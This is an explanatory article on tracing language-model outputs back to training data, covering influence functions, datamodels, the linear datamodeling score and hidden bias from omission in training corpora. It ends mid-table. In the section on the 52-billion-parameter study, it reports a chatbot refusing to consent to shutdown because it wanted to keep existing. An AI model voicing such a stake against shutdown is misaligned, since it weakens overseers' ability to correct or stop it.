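# Tracing a language model's answers to its training data, and finding hidden bias

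## What does it mean for training data to shape a response?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of existing text, called its training data, so what it writes about medieval Norway or a contested election depends on what that text contained. Training data attribution is the research field that estimates how much each part of the training data contributed to a given output. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) splits the task into three choices: which behaviour of the model to explain, which units of data to credit (single words, documents or whole domains of text), and how to measure influence. The results matter to authors who want credit, engineers looking for bad data, and anyone who suspects that a chatbot's answers lean one way and wants to know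 why.

### From web pages to parameters

Developers collect text, mostly from the web, and then discard most of it. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its Olmo models along with the models, so others can check its figures. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages that a language classifier did not recognise as English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Removing copies, near-copies and repeated boilerplate reduced the count to 9.7 billion, less than four per cent of the original number.

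The Olmo team also changed the proportions of the surviving pages. It sorted them into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, using scores from a classifier trained to favor text that resembles explanatory answers and chatbot conversations. The team then trained many tiny models on different blends, fitted a formula that predicted test performance from the blend, and chose the blend with the best predicted performance. That blend gave science, technology and software a much larger share than they have on the web. Within each topic, the team repeated the best pages up to seven times and left out the worst. Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 0.04% of the resulting mix of 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

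The model is a fixed arrangement of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower probability means a higher loss. If the text is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is 1.39; at 0.5 it would be 0.69. The training program then computes the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. It averages the gradients over a batch of texts, adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with new batches hundreds of thousands of times.

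Later training stages use less data, chosen more deliberately. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open-data models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes every stage. The developers pretrained four of the models on 22 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion tokens of the project's pretraining text were synthetic, meaning generated by software, mostly other language models. A middle stage continued next-token prediction on more carefully chosen text. Post-training then adjusted the models on instructions and tasks. For the largest model, the developers trained five separate specialists by rewarding successful behaviour, merged their parameters into a single model, and finished by training it on demonstrations of good answers. Olmo 3's post-training also uses pairs of better and worse answers to teach the model to prefer the better ones.

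Training leaves no record inside the model of which texts shaped its parameters. A parameter's final value is its starting value plus the sum of many small adjustments. Each adjustment averages over many texts, and its size and direction depend on the earlier ones. Nobody can recover the individual adjustments from the total. The model also has very little room for such a record. The published training data for K2-Horizon take up 21.6 terabytes, while the finished 32-billion-parameter model takes up 70 gigabytes, about a three-hundredth as much. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) call this a transparency gap, because parameters do not by default link back to the data behind them. Even when a model can reproduce a passage nearly word for word, which researchers call memorisation, no marker in the parameters identifies the page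 it came from.

A developer can log which documents went into which training batch. The log shows that the model was exposed to a document, but not that the document made any difference. Showing that it did requires first defining what counts as a difference.

### Influence as a counterfactual

Researchers usually answer this by asking what would have happened if the model had trained on different data. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the question in a way that most later work follows. It fixes a query (a prompt together with the response whose origins are in question), a number to measure (such as the probability that the model gives to that response), and the training recipe. Only the data varies, so the measured number is a function F(S) of the subset S of documents on which the model trained. Influence is then how F changes when S changes.

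Two training runs on identical data give slightly different models, because the random starting values and the order of the batches differ. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) therefore defines F(S) as the average output over that randomness. Without the average, one could mistake a chance difference between runs for the effect of a document.

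"How F changes when S changes" still covers several different questions, which Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, separate:

- **Removal.** Take out one document z and retrain. The change in output, F(S without z) − F(S), is the leave-one-out effect.
- **Reweighting.** Keep the document, but multiply its weight in the loss by 1 + ε, with ε tiny. The quantity of interest is the slope: how fast the output changes with ε, at ε = 0.
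- **Replacement.** Swap the whole mixture w for another mixture w′, say one with half as much news and twice as much fiction, and compare the two resulting models.

Matlin and colleagues warn against using an estimate for one of these actions to draw conclusions about another. Removing a document means changing ε from 0 to −1, so the slope at 0 predicts the outcome only if the curve is close to straight over that whole range. Influence functions, formulas that approximate the leave-one-out effect from gradients, rely on this extrapolation. Replacement is even harder to predict from the slope, because it changes millions of documents at once and their combined effect may not equal the sum of their individual effects.

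The choice among the three should depend on what someone wants to do. An author demanding deletion is asking about removal. A regulator might want to know whether a model would describe a war differently if its developer had licensed other newspapers. That question is about replacement, and a list of high-scoring individual articles won't answer it.

### Influence and support

People use the word "source" for two different relations between a document and a response, which *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls contributive and corroborative attribution. A document contributes if it influenced the model in the counterfactual sense above. It corroborates, or supports, if it states or backs up what the response asserts. If a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres, any astronomy page with that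 figure supports the answer, even a page put online after training ended, which cannot have influenced the model.

A passage can also influence a response without supporting it, and this case matters more for finding errors. *ContextCite* (2024), which traces responses to passages in the prompt rather than to training data, gives the example of a model that misreads a fact and writes something false. A search for passages that support the false statement may find nothing, but a search for influence should find the passage that the model misread.

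Measurements also show a difference between support and influence. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text and looked for the passages behind its factual predictions. To test for support, they checked whether the retrieved passages stated the fact. To test for influence, they gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, was better at finding passages that stated the fact. A method based on gradients was better at finding passages that raised the probability of the correct answer. Some of those passages never stated the fact and only strengthened the model's expectations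 about a name or a type of relation, such as which countries tend to follow "is located in".

The links a chatbot displays beside its answer at best support what it said. The linked pages may or may not have influenced the model's parameters. The gap between support and influence does seem to narrow with scale. Chang and colleagues found that the two agreed more closely as models grew and trained on more text.

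### Two documents, one fact

Even a clear definition of influence can give odd results. In an invented example, documents A and B state the same fact in different words, and nothing else in the corpus mentions it. A model trained with one or both documents gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, while a model trained with neither gives it 0.1, so removing just one of the two changes nothing.

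| Documents in the training set | Probability of the right answer | Sum of scores, at 0.4 each |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.1 | 0 |
| A only | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B only | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The real model trained on both A and B. Removing only A leaves the probability at 0.9, because the model can still learn the fact from B, so the leave-one-out effect of A is 0. The effect of B is 0 for the same reason. Removing both lowers the probability by 0.8. Adding up the individual effects would therefore wrongly suggest that the two documents had no effect on the answer, even though they are the only ones that contain it.

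Neither zero is a mistake. Each correctly answers the question "would deleting this one document have mattered?" The mistake lies in the adding up. With a and b equal to 1 when the document is present and 0 when it is absent, the output is 0.1 + 0.8(a + b − ab), and the last term, the product, has no place in any sum of separate scores. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, analyse this "at least one of them" pattern in general and show that larger sets of interchangeable sources produce products of more and more terms. (The table does not settle the reweighting question, by the way. It covers presence and absence only, and a little extra weight on A might still push 0.9 up slightly.)

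Real corpora contain many such cases. Deduplication like that used for Olmo 3 catches copies and near-copies, but it misses two reports that describe the same event in different words. Chang and colleagues used a reference set containing only the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles, and even there an average of 2.5 sentences stated each fact. This is one reason to trace answers to groups of documents instead of single ones.

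### The linear datamodeling score

Attribution methods produce scores, and somebody has to check them. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of test. One checks whether a method ranks known supporting examples first, which rewards finding support. The other checks whether the scores predict what happens when a model trains on different data. The standard test of the second kind is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park and colleagues introduced. It works as follows:

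1. Choose a query and a number to measure, such as the loss on a particular answer.
2. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, often half of the whole.
3. Train a new model on each subset, preferably several times with different random seeds, and average the measured number over the seeds.
4. For each subset, add up the scores that the attribution method gave to the documents in it. The sum is the method's prediction for that subset.
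5. Rank the subsets by prediction, rank them again by actual outcome, and compute the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's rank correlation).
6. Repeat for many queries and average.

A score of 1 means the method ranked all the subsets correctly, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance. Because the score depends only on the ranking, a method can score well even if its estimates of the size of an effect are far off.

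Step 4 assumes that effects add, which Deng and colleagues point out is not theoretically justified for many popular methods. In the two-document case, a method that reported the true leave-one-out effects, 0 and 0, would predict the same value for every subset, so its correlation would be undefined. When each subset contains half of a large corpus, the four rows of the table occur about equally often. Adding A then helps by 0.8 when B is missing and by 0 when B is present, an average of 0.4. The same is true of B, and scoring each document at 0.4 gives the best additive prediction, with a correlation of about 0.82. The LDS therefore favors scores that reflect average effects across half-sized corpora, which can differ sharply from the effect of deleting one document from the full corpus. Heidari and colleagues tested the effect of assuming additivity in a small reasoning task with eight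 groups of training data. One of their models predicted the ranking of unseen subsets with a correlation of 0.74 when it used its joint predictions, but only 0.39 after they reduced it to a sum of individual scores.

Training noise also lowers the score. Vary and colleagues show that when results are averaged over R training runs per subset, the remaining noise divides the ordinary (Pearson) correlation by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the ratio of the variation due to training randomness to the variation due to the data. In their image-classification test, the median λ was 3.43, so a flawless method would score about 0.77 with five runs per subset and below 0.5 with one. For the small language model GPT-2, where λ was 0.39, it would score 0.96 with five runs. Two published scores are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same number of runs per subset or the experimenters correct for the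 noise. The correction proposed by Vary and colleagues reproduces the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer training runs.

Cost is the larger obstacle. The evaluation in *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on more efficient attribution, required training five small GPT-2 models from scratch on each of 100 subsets of the data, or 500 models in all. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing bill for one 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at about 2.75 million dollars. Five hundred pretraining runs at that size, each on half the data, would cost more than half a billion dollars. No one tests attribution on large models this way, so the evidence from the LDS comes from small models, and applying it to large ones is an extrapolation.

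### Bias, hidden bias and omission

A model has a bias when its answers to many questions, worded in many ways, lean in the same direction relative to a stated standard, such as the available evidence or the range of views among the people concerned. One lopsided answer is not enough, and without a standard the word "bias" has no clear meaning. A bias is hidden when users cannot see its source. An omission is the absence or scarcity, in the corpus, of text by or about some group, place, language or view. Omissions often have ordinary causes, such as Olmo 3's English-only filter, which was adopted openly and for practical reasons.

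Suppose a corpus holds 400 articles about a dam, nearly all from the ministry that built it, and three from villagers who lost their homes. When asked about the dam, a model trained on this corpus reports the megawatts, the construction dates and the number of households with new electricity, but not the lost homes. Every sentence is true, so a careful reader who looks each one up will find support for it and become more confident in the answer. Checking for support cannot expose this kind of slant, because the problem is which facts the answer leaves out.

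A chatbot's reply helps conceal bias from its training data because it blends many sources into one even tone, usually without showing which sentence came from where. Newspaper readers can at least allow for the paper's reputation. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies deploy these systems as standalone sources of information, that about a quarter of ChatGPT queries seek information, and that users cannot tell whether the outputs are trustworthy. Readers cannot check the training data either, because commercial services do not disclose it.

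Attribution methods that score documents also miss omissions, because they score only what is in the corpus. Such a method may show that the ministry's articles shaped the answer about the dam, but it can't score the villagers' unwritten or uncollected accounts, because there is nothing to remove or reweight. Their absence can be detected only by asking the replacement question and comparing the model with one trained on those accounts.

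## How do gradients reveal which documents mattered?

Retraining a large model without one document takes about as much computation as training it the first time, and a corpus can hold billions of documents. Influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation on the finished model. Frank Hampel developed the idea in 1974 to study how much a statistical estimate depends on single data points, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

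### Deriving the formula

The calculation starts from the reweighting question of how much the loss on the query would change if one document counted slightly more in training. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) gives a short derivation. Let θ stand for all the model's parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on document z, and J(θ) for the average loss over the N documents in the corpus. Suppose training has found the parameters θ* that minimize J. The gradient of J is zero at θ*, since otherwise a small step would lower J further.

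1. Multiply the weight of document z by 1 + ε, with ε tiny. The quantity to minimise is now J(θ) + (ε/N) L(z, θ).
2. Its lowest point lies at θ* + Δ, a small distance Δ from the old one. The new gradient is zero at that point: ∇J(θ* + Δ) + (ε/N) ∇L(z, θ* + Δ) = 0.
3. Close to θ*, the gradient of J grows in proportion to the distance moved, so ∇J(θ* + Δ) ≈ HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the training error curves around the trained parameters. Writing g_z for the document's gradient at θ*, the equation in step 2 becomes HΔ + (ε/N) g_z ≈ 0.
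4. Solving for the movement gives Δ ≈ −(ε/N) H⁻¹g_z.
5. The loss on the query changes by its own gradient g_q times that movement, which is −(ε/N) g_q · H⁻¹g_z.

The factor ε/N is the same for every document, so it has no effect on the ranking. What remains is the influence score:

influence of z on q = g_q · H⁻¹g_z

A positive score means that giving the document more weight lowers the loss on the query, making the response more probable. A negative score means the reverse. Deleting the document corresponds to ε = −1, so the formula predicts that the log-probability of the response will fall by the score divided by N. Some papers measure the log-probability of the response instead of its loss, so they put a minus sign in front of the formula. The score stays the same because the query's gradient also changes sign.

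g_z shows how hard the document pushes on each parameter, and g_q shows how sensitive the response is to each parameter. The inverse Hessian converts each push into a change in the parameter. If the training error curves steeply, a push from one document barely moves the parameter, because the error on many other documents depends on its current value. If the error is nearly flat, the same push moves the parameter a long way, because the error on other documents depends little on its value.

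### An example with two parameters

A hypothetical model has two parameters. Its Hessian is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so the loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second. The query's gradient is (2, 1).

| Document | Gradient g | Plain dot product with (2, 1) | H⁻¹g | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 4 | (0.5, 0) | 1 |
| B | (0, 3) | 3 | (0, 3) | 3 |

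The plain dot product ranks A above B, 4 to 3, because A pushes on the parameter to which the query is most sensitive. But that parameter is stiff, so A's score is divided by 4 and falls to 1. B pushes on the loose parameter and keeps its score of 3, so it now ranks above A. A third document with gradient (0, −3) would score −3, because training on it would make the response less likely.

Real Hessians also have nonzero entries off the diagonal. These describe parameters that depend on each other, so changing one also shifts another. A document can therefore influence a response even if their gradients have no parameter in common.

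### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation requires a training error with a single lowest point, a training run that reached it, and a Hessian that has an inverse. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, can meet all three conditions. Neural networks usually meet none of them. Their training error has many low points, and the random starting values help determine which one training approaches. Developers often stop before reaching any of them, to save money or to keep the model from fitting its training data too closely. The Hessian may also have flat directions, where the curvature is zero, and then it has no inverse because inverting it would mean dividing by zero. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), which proposes a method that does without the Hessian, explains that the inverse matters because, when it exists, each small reweighting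 has exactly one new minimum near the old one.

The usual fix is damping, in which the person running the calculation chooses a constant λ and adds it to the curvature in every direction. This makes the inverse exist, but it also changes the scores. In the two-parameter example, the damped scores are 4/(4 + λ) for A and 3/(1 + λ) for B. B scores higher when λ is below 8. Above that, A scores higher, as it does with the plain dot product.

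In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) tested how much these violations matter. They trained small networks, deleted 20 random training examples one at a time, retrained after each deletion, and compared the results with the formula's predictions. For logistic regression, the predictions closely matched the results. For five networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the correlation between predictions and results ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 when the networks were retrained from scratch, and from −0.28 to 0.51 when training continued from the finished parameters.

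The team then split the mismatch into five parts. Two are ordinary errors, because the effect of a deletion is not quite linear in ε and software solves the equation with the Hessian only approximately. The other three arise because retraining starts from scratch, damping holds the parameters near their old values, and the original run stopped early. Since it stopped early, further training changes the model even if no document is removed. These three parts made up most of the mismatch in every task, including one with a two-layer language model.

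Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions instead give a good estimate of how the finished model would respond if one document's weight were changed and the parameters were adjusted to suit. The adjustment is penalized for departing from the model's existing predictions on the training data and for moving the parameters far. They named the result the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. On the same five networks, influence scores correlated with it at 0.81 to 0.99.

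Influence scores may match retraining results poorly in part because of the retraining itself. Deleting one example changes a model very little, and Hong and colleagues cite later work attributing much of the mismatch to the randomness of training. Even so, it is safest to read an influence score as an estimate of how the finished model's answer would shift if someone gave slightly more or less weight to one document. It is weaker evidence about what a different training run would have produced. The straight-line approximation also became much worse as Bae and colleagues removed larger shares of the data, which makes it less useful for predicting the effect of a different mixture of sources.

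### Making the calculation affordable

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, which would fill nearly 100 exabytes at two bytes each. The number of operations needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters, and for this model that cube is about 3 × 10²⁹. Iterative methods avoid building the matrix by solving the equation for one query at a time. LiSSA, the standard iterative method, often needs thousands of steps for each query, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient.

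The alternative that takes the least compute is to leave out the Hessian and rank documents by plain gradient similarity. This amounts to assuming that the loss curves equally in every direction. TracIn (2020) applies this idea to checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. At each checkpoint, it multiplies the dot product of the two gradients by the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps at that point, and then it adds up the results. TracIn therefore doesn't require training to have reached a minimum, but it doesn't account for how training on other documents may later undo a change that one document caused. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also uses saved checkpoints, taken from an existing pretraining run, to estimate influence without tying it to a particular task.

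K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the Hessian in three steps. First, it substitutes the Gauss–Newton matrix, which includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but ignores the curvature of the network itself. This matrix never has negative curvature, so any positive damping makes it invertible. Second, K-FAC treats the network's layers as independent, which leaves one block per layer. Third, it builds each block from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block has about 280 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have about 34 million in total.

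The third stage is accurate only if a layer's inputs and its output gradients vary independently, which they generally do not. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, corrects part of the error. It keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one, using gradients from sampled texts. Hong and colleagues tested the stages on a tiny network trained with 1,617 images of digits. Better approximations of the Hessian generally gave better linear datamodeling scores, and the step from EK-FAC down to K-FAC accounted for between 41 and 60 per cent of the total approximation error, depending on how long the network had trained. They warn that the ordering may not hold for larger models. EK-FAC is still used for language models, for instance in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026).

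Once the Hessian is manageable, most of the remaining computation goes into the document gradients. Computing them for a whole corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining. LoGra reduces the computation needed for repeated queries by compressing each gradient and storing it. A layer's gradient is a table of numbers with a row for each output and a column for each input, and LoGra multiplies it on both sides by narrow matrices to shrink it. Shrinking a 4,096 by 4,096 table to 64 by 64, for example, reduces 16.8 million numbers to 4,096. Curvature is also easier to handle with so few numbers, and a new query requires only its own gradient and a search through the stored ones. Storage then becomes the bottleneck, as *LoRIF* points out. With 100 such small tables per document, at two bytes a number, the 9.7 billion documents in Olmo 3's deduplicated web collection would need about 8 petabytes.

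TrackStar, the gradient-based method that Chang and colleagues compared with text search, compresses gradients with random projections and estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. Part of that estimate can come from queries of the same kind, which reduces the influence of features they all share, such as a sentence template. TrackStar uses the estimate to correct each gradient, then scales the result to length one before taking the dot product. Without this scaling, odd documents with very large gradients tend to rank high for every query.

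Once gradients are scaled to length one, the score measures how specifically a document bears on a query, but it no longer estimates how much the response would change if the document were removed. In the two-parameter example, splitting the Hessian correction equally between the query and document gradients makes the query (1, 1), A (1, 0) and B (0, 3). B scores 3 to A's 1 before scaling, but both score 0.71 afterwards because B's lead came from the size of its gradient.

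### Training on the answer instead

Swapping the query and the document in the influence formula leaves g_q · H⁻¹g_z unchanged, because the Hessian is symmetric. Researchers can therefore train the finished model briefly on its own output and see which training texts it then predicts better. In the two-parameter example, a small step on the query moves the parameters in the direction (0.5, 1). This lowers the loss on A by 1 unit and the loss on B by 3, the same scores as before.

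*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on this principle. Starting from the trained model, the method takes ten steps that make a generated text more likely and, separately, ten steps that make it less likely. A rough estimate of curvature, with one number per parameter, keeps both versions from forgetting too much of what the model had learned. The method then computes the loss on every training text under each version and ranks the texts by the absolute difference. It doesn't need a separate gradient for each training text, but it still reads the entire corpus twice for each output, which Berdoz and colleagues call impractical for industrial models.

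They tried it on two small models in the style of GPT-2, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and the other on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. Given the prompt "Ancient Rome.", the Wikipedia model wrote a sentence containing "centered on the city of Rome", and the method's top result was a training text with that exact phrase. The team scored the rankings with Chang and colleagues' test of one extra training step, but counted both increases and decreases in the probability of the generated text.

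On Wikipedia, BM25 did better than the new method with only the top text. It shifted the probability by 159 per cent on average, compared with 134 per cent for the new method and under 2 per cent for random texts. The new method did better with the top three or more. On the books, a search tool based on text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) did best with the top one, three and seven texts, and the new method with the top five and with ten or more. TrackStar did poorly on both, but Berdoz and colleagues ran it without its query-specific curvature estimate.

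That score favours a method of this kind, since both rely on small training steps taken from the same finished model. Full retraining gives better evidence. The team took four passages generated by the books model, removed the top 20, 50 or 100 texts that each method chose for each passage, and trained new models without them. Removing the new method's choices raised the loss on the passages more than removing any competitor's, but four passages are very few. The ranking also uses absolute differences, so it cannot separate texts that made a response more likely from texts that made it less likely, which is a serious gap for anyone trying to explain which way an answer leans.

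### Influence in a 52-billion-parameter model

Before 2023, the largest models studied with influence functions had 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to study four of Anthropic's language models, with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They compressed the query gradients so that many could fit in memory at once and share a single pass over the training text. Most searches covered at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each. For some queries, the team searched only 10,000 passages that shared words with the query, though this misses any influential passage with different wording.

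The most consistent finding was that the largest model's top passages were related in meaning to the text being traced, while the smallest model's often only shared words with it. In one test, a chatbot refused to consent to being shut down, saying that it wanted to continue existing and learning. The smallest model's top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with this reply, but were about Anglican bishops in the American colonies and Israeli coalition politics. The largest model's included a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's crew talks to its computer, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. For a word problem about selling clips, the smallest model's top passages included several that merely repeated words such as "add", and one from a lawsuit about clips on an elevator. The largest model's top passages worked through other mathematical problems.

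The team also took the ten most influential English passages for two queries and translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence, like abstraction, grew with model size. If this holds for today's systems, a slant in English text could affect answers in languages where few people have written about the subject. Simple facts were an exception to the trend towards abstraction, because even for the smallest model, the top passages often contained the information needed to complete the sentence.

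Grosse and colleagues found no passage that accounted for a whole response, except when the response was a famous quotation, in which case the top results contained the quotation itself. On their scale, a score of 1 means that one extra copy of a passage in the training data would multiply the probability of the response by about 2.7. Among eight queries they plotted for the largest model, no passage reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. Influence was still uneven. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of passages supplied 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

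Word order had a surprisingly large effect on influence. Grosse and colleagues invented a president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia, and measured the influence of made-up training sentences on a query that gave the office first and the name second. Sentences in the same order had high influence, even when reworded. Sentences that put the name first had much less, and removing the rest of the information from them made no difference, so their influence came from the name alone. Flipping the order of English passages and their Mandarin translations cut their influence on a translation query by a factor of ten or more. The researchers caution that a full training run might still teach the connection in ways that a calculation around the final parameters cannot detect.

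Many of the responses came from a chatbot that had gone through post-training, but the influence calculations used only smaller, pretrained models. The team therefore says the results show which texts helped make a response available to the model before post-training, not why the finished assistant gave that response rather than another. This matters for hidden bias, which may enter at either stage. The calculations also covered only the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the network's parameters.

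The lists of top passages also warrant some caution. The team set aside passages whose influence was concentrated in a handful of tokens because these often looked irrelevant, but it did not know whether their high scores were errors or real effects. It also checked the scores against the PBRF rather than against retrained models. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA in that check and needed far less computation for many queries. Plain gradient similarity did worse than both, and its top passages for the 810-million-parameter model had no visible connection to the query.

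### Facts and procedures

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) examined whether two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, draw on the same sort of text to answer factual questions and mathematical reasoning questions. Each model answered 40 factual questions, half of them correctly, and 40 reasoning questions of types it could usually solve. The reasoning questions involved short sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or simple equations. The team used EK-FAC to score how much each of 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, influenced each full answer, including the working.

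The team then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question, using keywords and a larger language model and checking the hits by hand:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The smaller share of factual answers for the larger model may only reflect its harder questions, such as what year a particular library opened. For reasoning, the influential documents tended to show a method. The top 100 documents included an explanation of how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation, for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. Material from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, was about ten times as common near the top of the rankings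 as in the training data as a whole.

Judging by the scores, documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. The correlation mostly disappeared when the team tried questions that looked like the reasoning problems but needed no reasoning. Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained.

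Ruis and colleagues acknowledge the main objection, which is that they searched only a sample of the training data, so the models might still look up the steps of a sum in rare documents that the sample missed. Their best evidence against this is that, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a partial search of the sample found documents containing answers to individual steps, and those documents had not ranked in the top 500. This makes simple lookup an unlikely explanation for these sums, but it is only weak evidence about harder reasoning. The team also removed high-scoring documents from a smaller fine-tuning dataset and retrained the 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell more than when they removed random documents or documents chosen by gradient similarity, which supports the scores in that setting but does not test them on pretraining data.

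If a political slant works like a fact, a short list of documents might explain it. If it works more like a procedure, such as a habit of quoting officials first, thousands of documents that never mention the question's topic may each contribute a little. We can't work out by arithmetic which is more common. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) applies influence functions to another kind of general pattern, the rules of grammar, and checks the attributions by retraining, using about 5,700 hours of GPU time.

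Ruis and colleagues took their answers from models that had been through instruction training, but they left those later training data out of the analysis, much as Grosse and colleagues had. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, offer a way to connect the two stages. They assume that fine-tuning leaves the parameters close to their pretrained values. A pretraining document first moves the pretrained parameters, and the fine-tuned parameters follow. The formula therefore needs two inverse Hessians, one for each stage:

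influence of z on q = g_q · (H_fine-tuned + αI)⁻¹ H_pretrained⁻¹ g_z

Here I is the identity matrix, and α sets how strongly the fine-tuned parameters stay tied to the pretrained ones. In Bao and colleagues' fact-tracing test, this version outperformed the single-stage formula. It assumes that the two sets of parameters stay close, which is reasonable for light fine-tuning but harder to defend for long post-training with rewards. To save computing time, they also score only documents similar in meaning to the query. This is sensible for tracing facts, but a document that shaped the answer without resembling the query gets no score.

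## Can influence be measured by changing the training set?

The direct way to measure a document's effect on a model is to train with and without it and compare the results. This takes far more compute than an influence function, but it needs no assumptions about the shape of the training error. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) showed in *Datamodels* how to estimate the effect of every training example from one large pool of retrained models.

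### Datamodels

A datamodel is a formula that predicts a model's output on one query from the list of examples that went into training. Building one takes four steps:

1. Draw a random subset of the training examples, typically half of them.
2. Train a new model on the subset and record its output on the query.
3. Repeat until there are many pairs of subsets and outputs.
4. Fit a linear formula to the pairs. It has a starting value plus one weight per example, which counts only when the example is in the subset. A penalty on large weights pushes the unimportant ones to zero.

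Each weight estimates how much the output rises, on average, when that example joins a random subset.

Ilyas and colleagues worked with image classifiers because these train quickly. Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small labelled photographs for training. They trained 300,000 networks on random halves of it, at 17 seconds each, or about 1,400 hours on one GPU. They used the same networks for all 10,000 test images. Across new subsets and all test images together, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was above 0.99.

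The datamodels also predicted the effect of removing chosen photographs instead of random ones, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (0.94 on a second dataset, of satellite images). For about half of the 300 test images examined, removing 250 or fewer well-chosen photographs made newly trained networks misclassify the image on average. A very small part of a training set can therefore determine an answer, at least in image classification.

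Other attribution methods try to predict the results of retraining, while a datamodel is fitted directly to those results, which makes it the natural standard for judging the others. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) in effect tests a method's scores as if they were a datamodel's weights. Datamodels are limited for audits because they describe the average model that a training recipe produces, rather than the particular model that a company deployed.

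For a large language model, a datamodel of this kind is even less practical than the LDS. Training Olmo 3's largest model 300,000 times on half its data would cost about 400 billion dollars. Even that would be too few models, because Ilyas and colleagues had six networks for every training example, and Olmo 3's corpus holds billions of documents. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) points out that retraining is too expensive even for choosing an attribution method's settings, such as the damping constant.

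Sorting the data into a few groups makes the task manageable. Heidari and colleagues used 24 groups in one reasoning task, which allow 16.8 million possible subsets, and predicted unseen outcomes after training on 512 or 1,024 of those subsets. Groups still interact. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on facts, a linear datamodel explained 58 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and one that allowed for joint effects explained 67 per cent.

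### Sharing credit among repeated sources

A datamodel's weights depend on the size of the random subsets, and the effect is large when many documents state the same fact. As in the earlier two-document example, each document adds 0.8 to the probability of the right answer if all the others that state the fact are missing, and nothing otherwise. With ten such documents and subsets that contain half the training set, the other nine are all missing in about one of every 512 draws, so each document gets a weight of about 0.8/512.

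| Score for each document | Two documents state the fact | Ten documents state the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 |
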